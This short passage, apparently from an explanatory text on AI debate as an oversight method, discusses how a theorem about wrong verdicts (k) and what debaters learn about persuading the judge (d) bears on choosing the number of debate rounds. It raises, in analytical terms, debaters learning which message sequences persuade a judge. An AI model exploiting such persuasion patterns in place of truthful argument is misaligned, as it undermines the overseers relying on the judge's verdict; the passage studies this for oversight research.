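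The theorem covers debates of any length, so adding rounds doesn't remove the problem. But it doesn't show that longer debates are worse, and the examples here all use one argument from each side, as in a single-critique protocol. A rebuttal could reduce k by preventing wrong verdicts, but it could also increase d by giving the debaters more to learn about which sequences of messages persuade the judge. If a rebuttal halved k from 20 to 10 but raised d from 5 to 15, k × d would rise from 100 to 150. Nobody has measured d for a human judge or a language model, so the theorem can't yet be used to choose the number of debate rounds in training.
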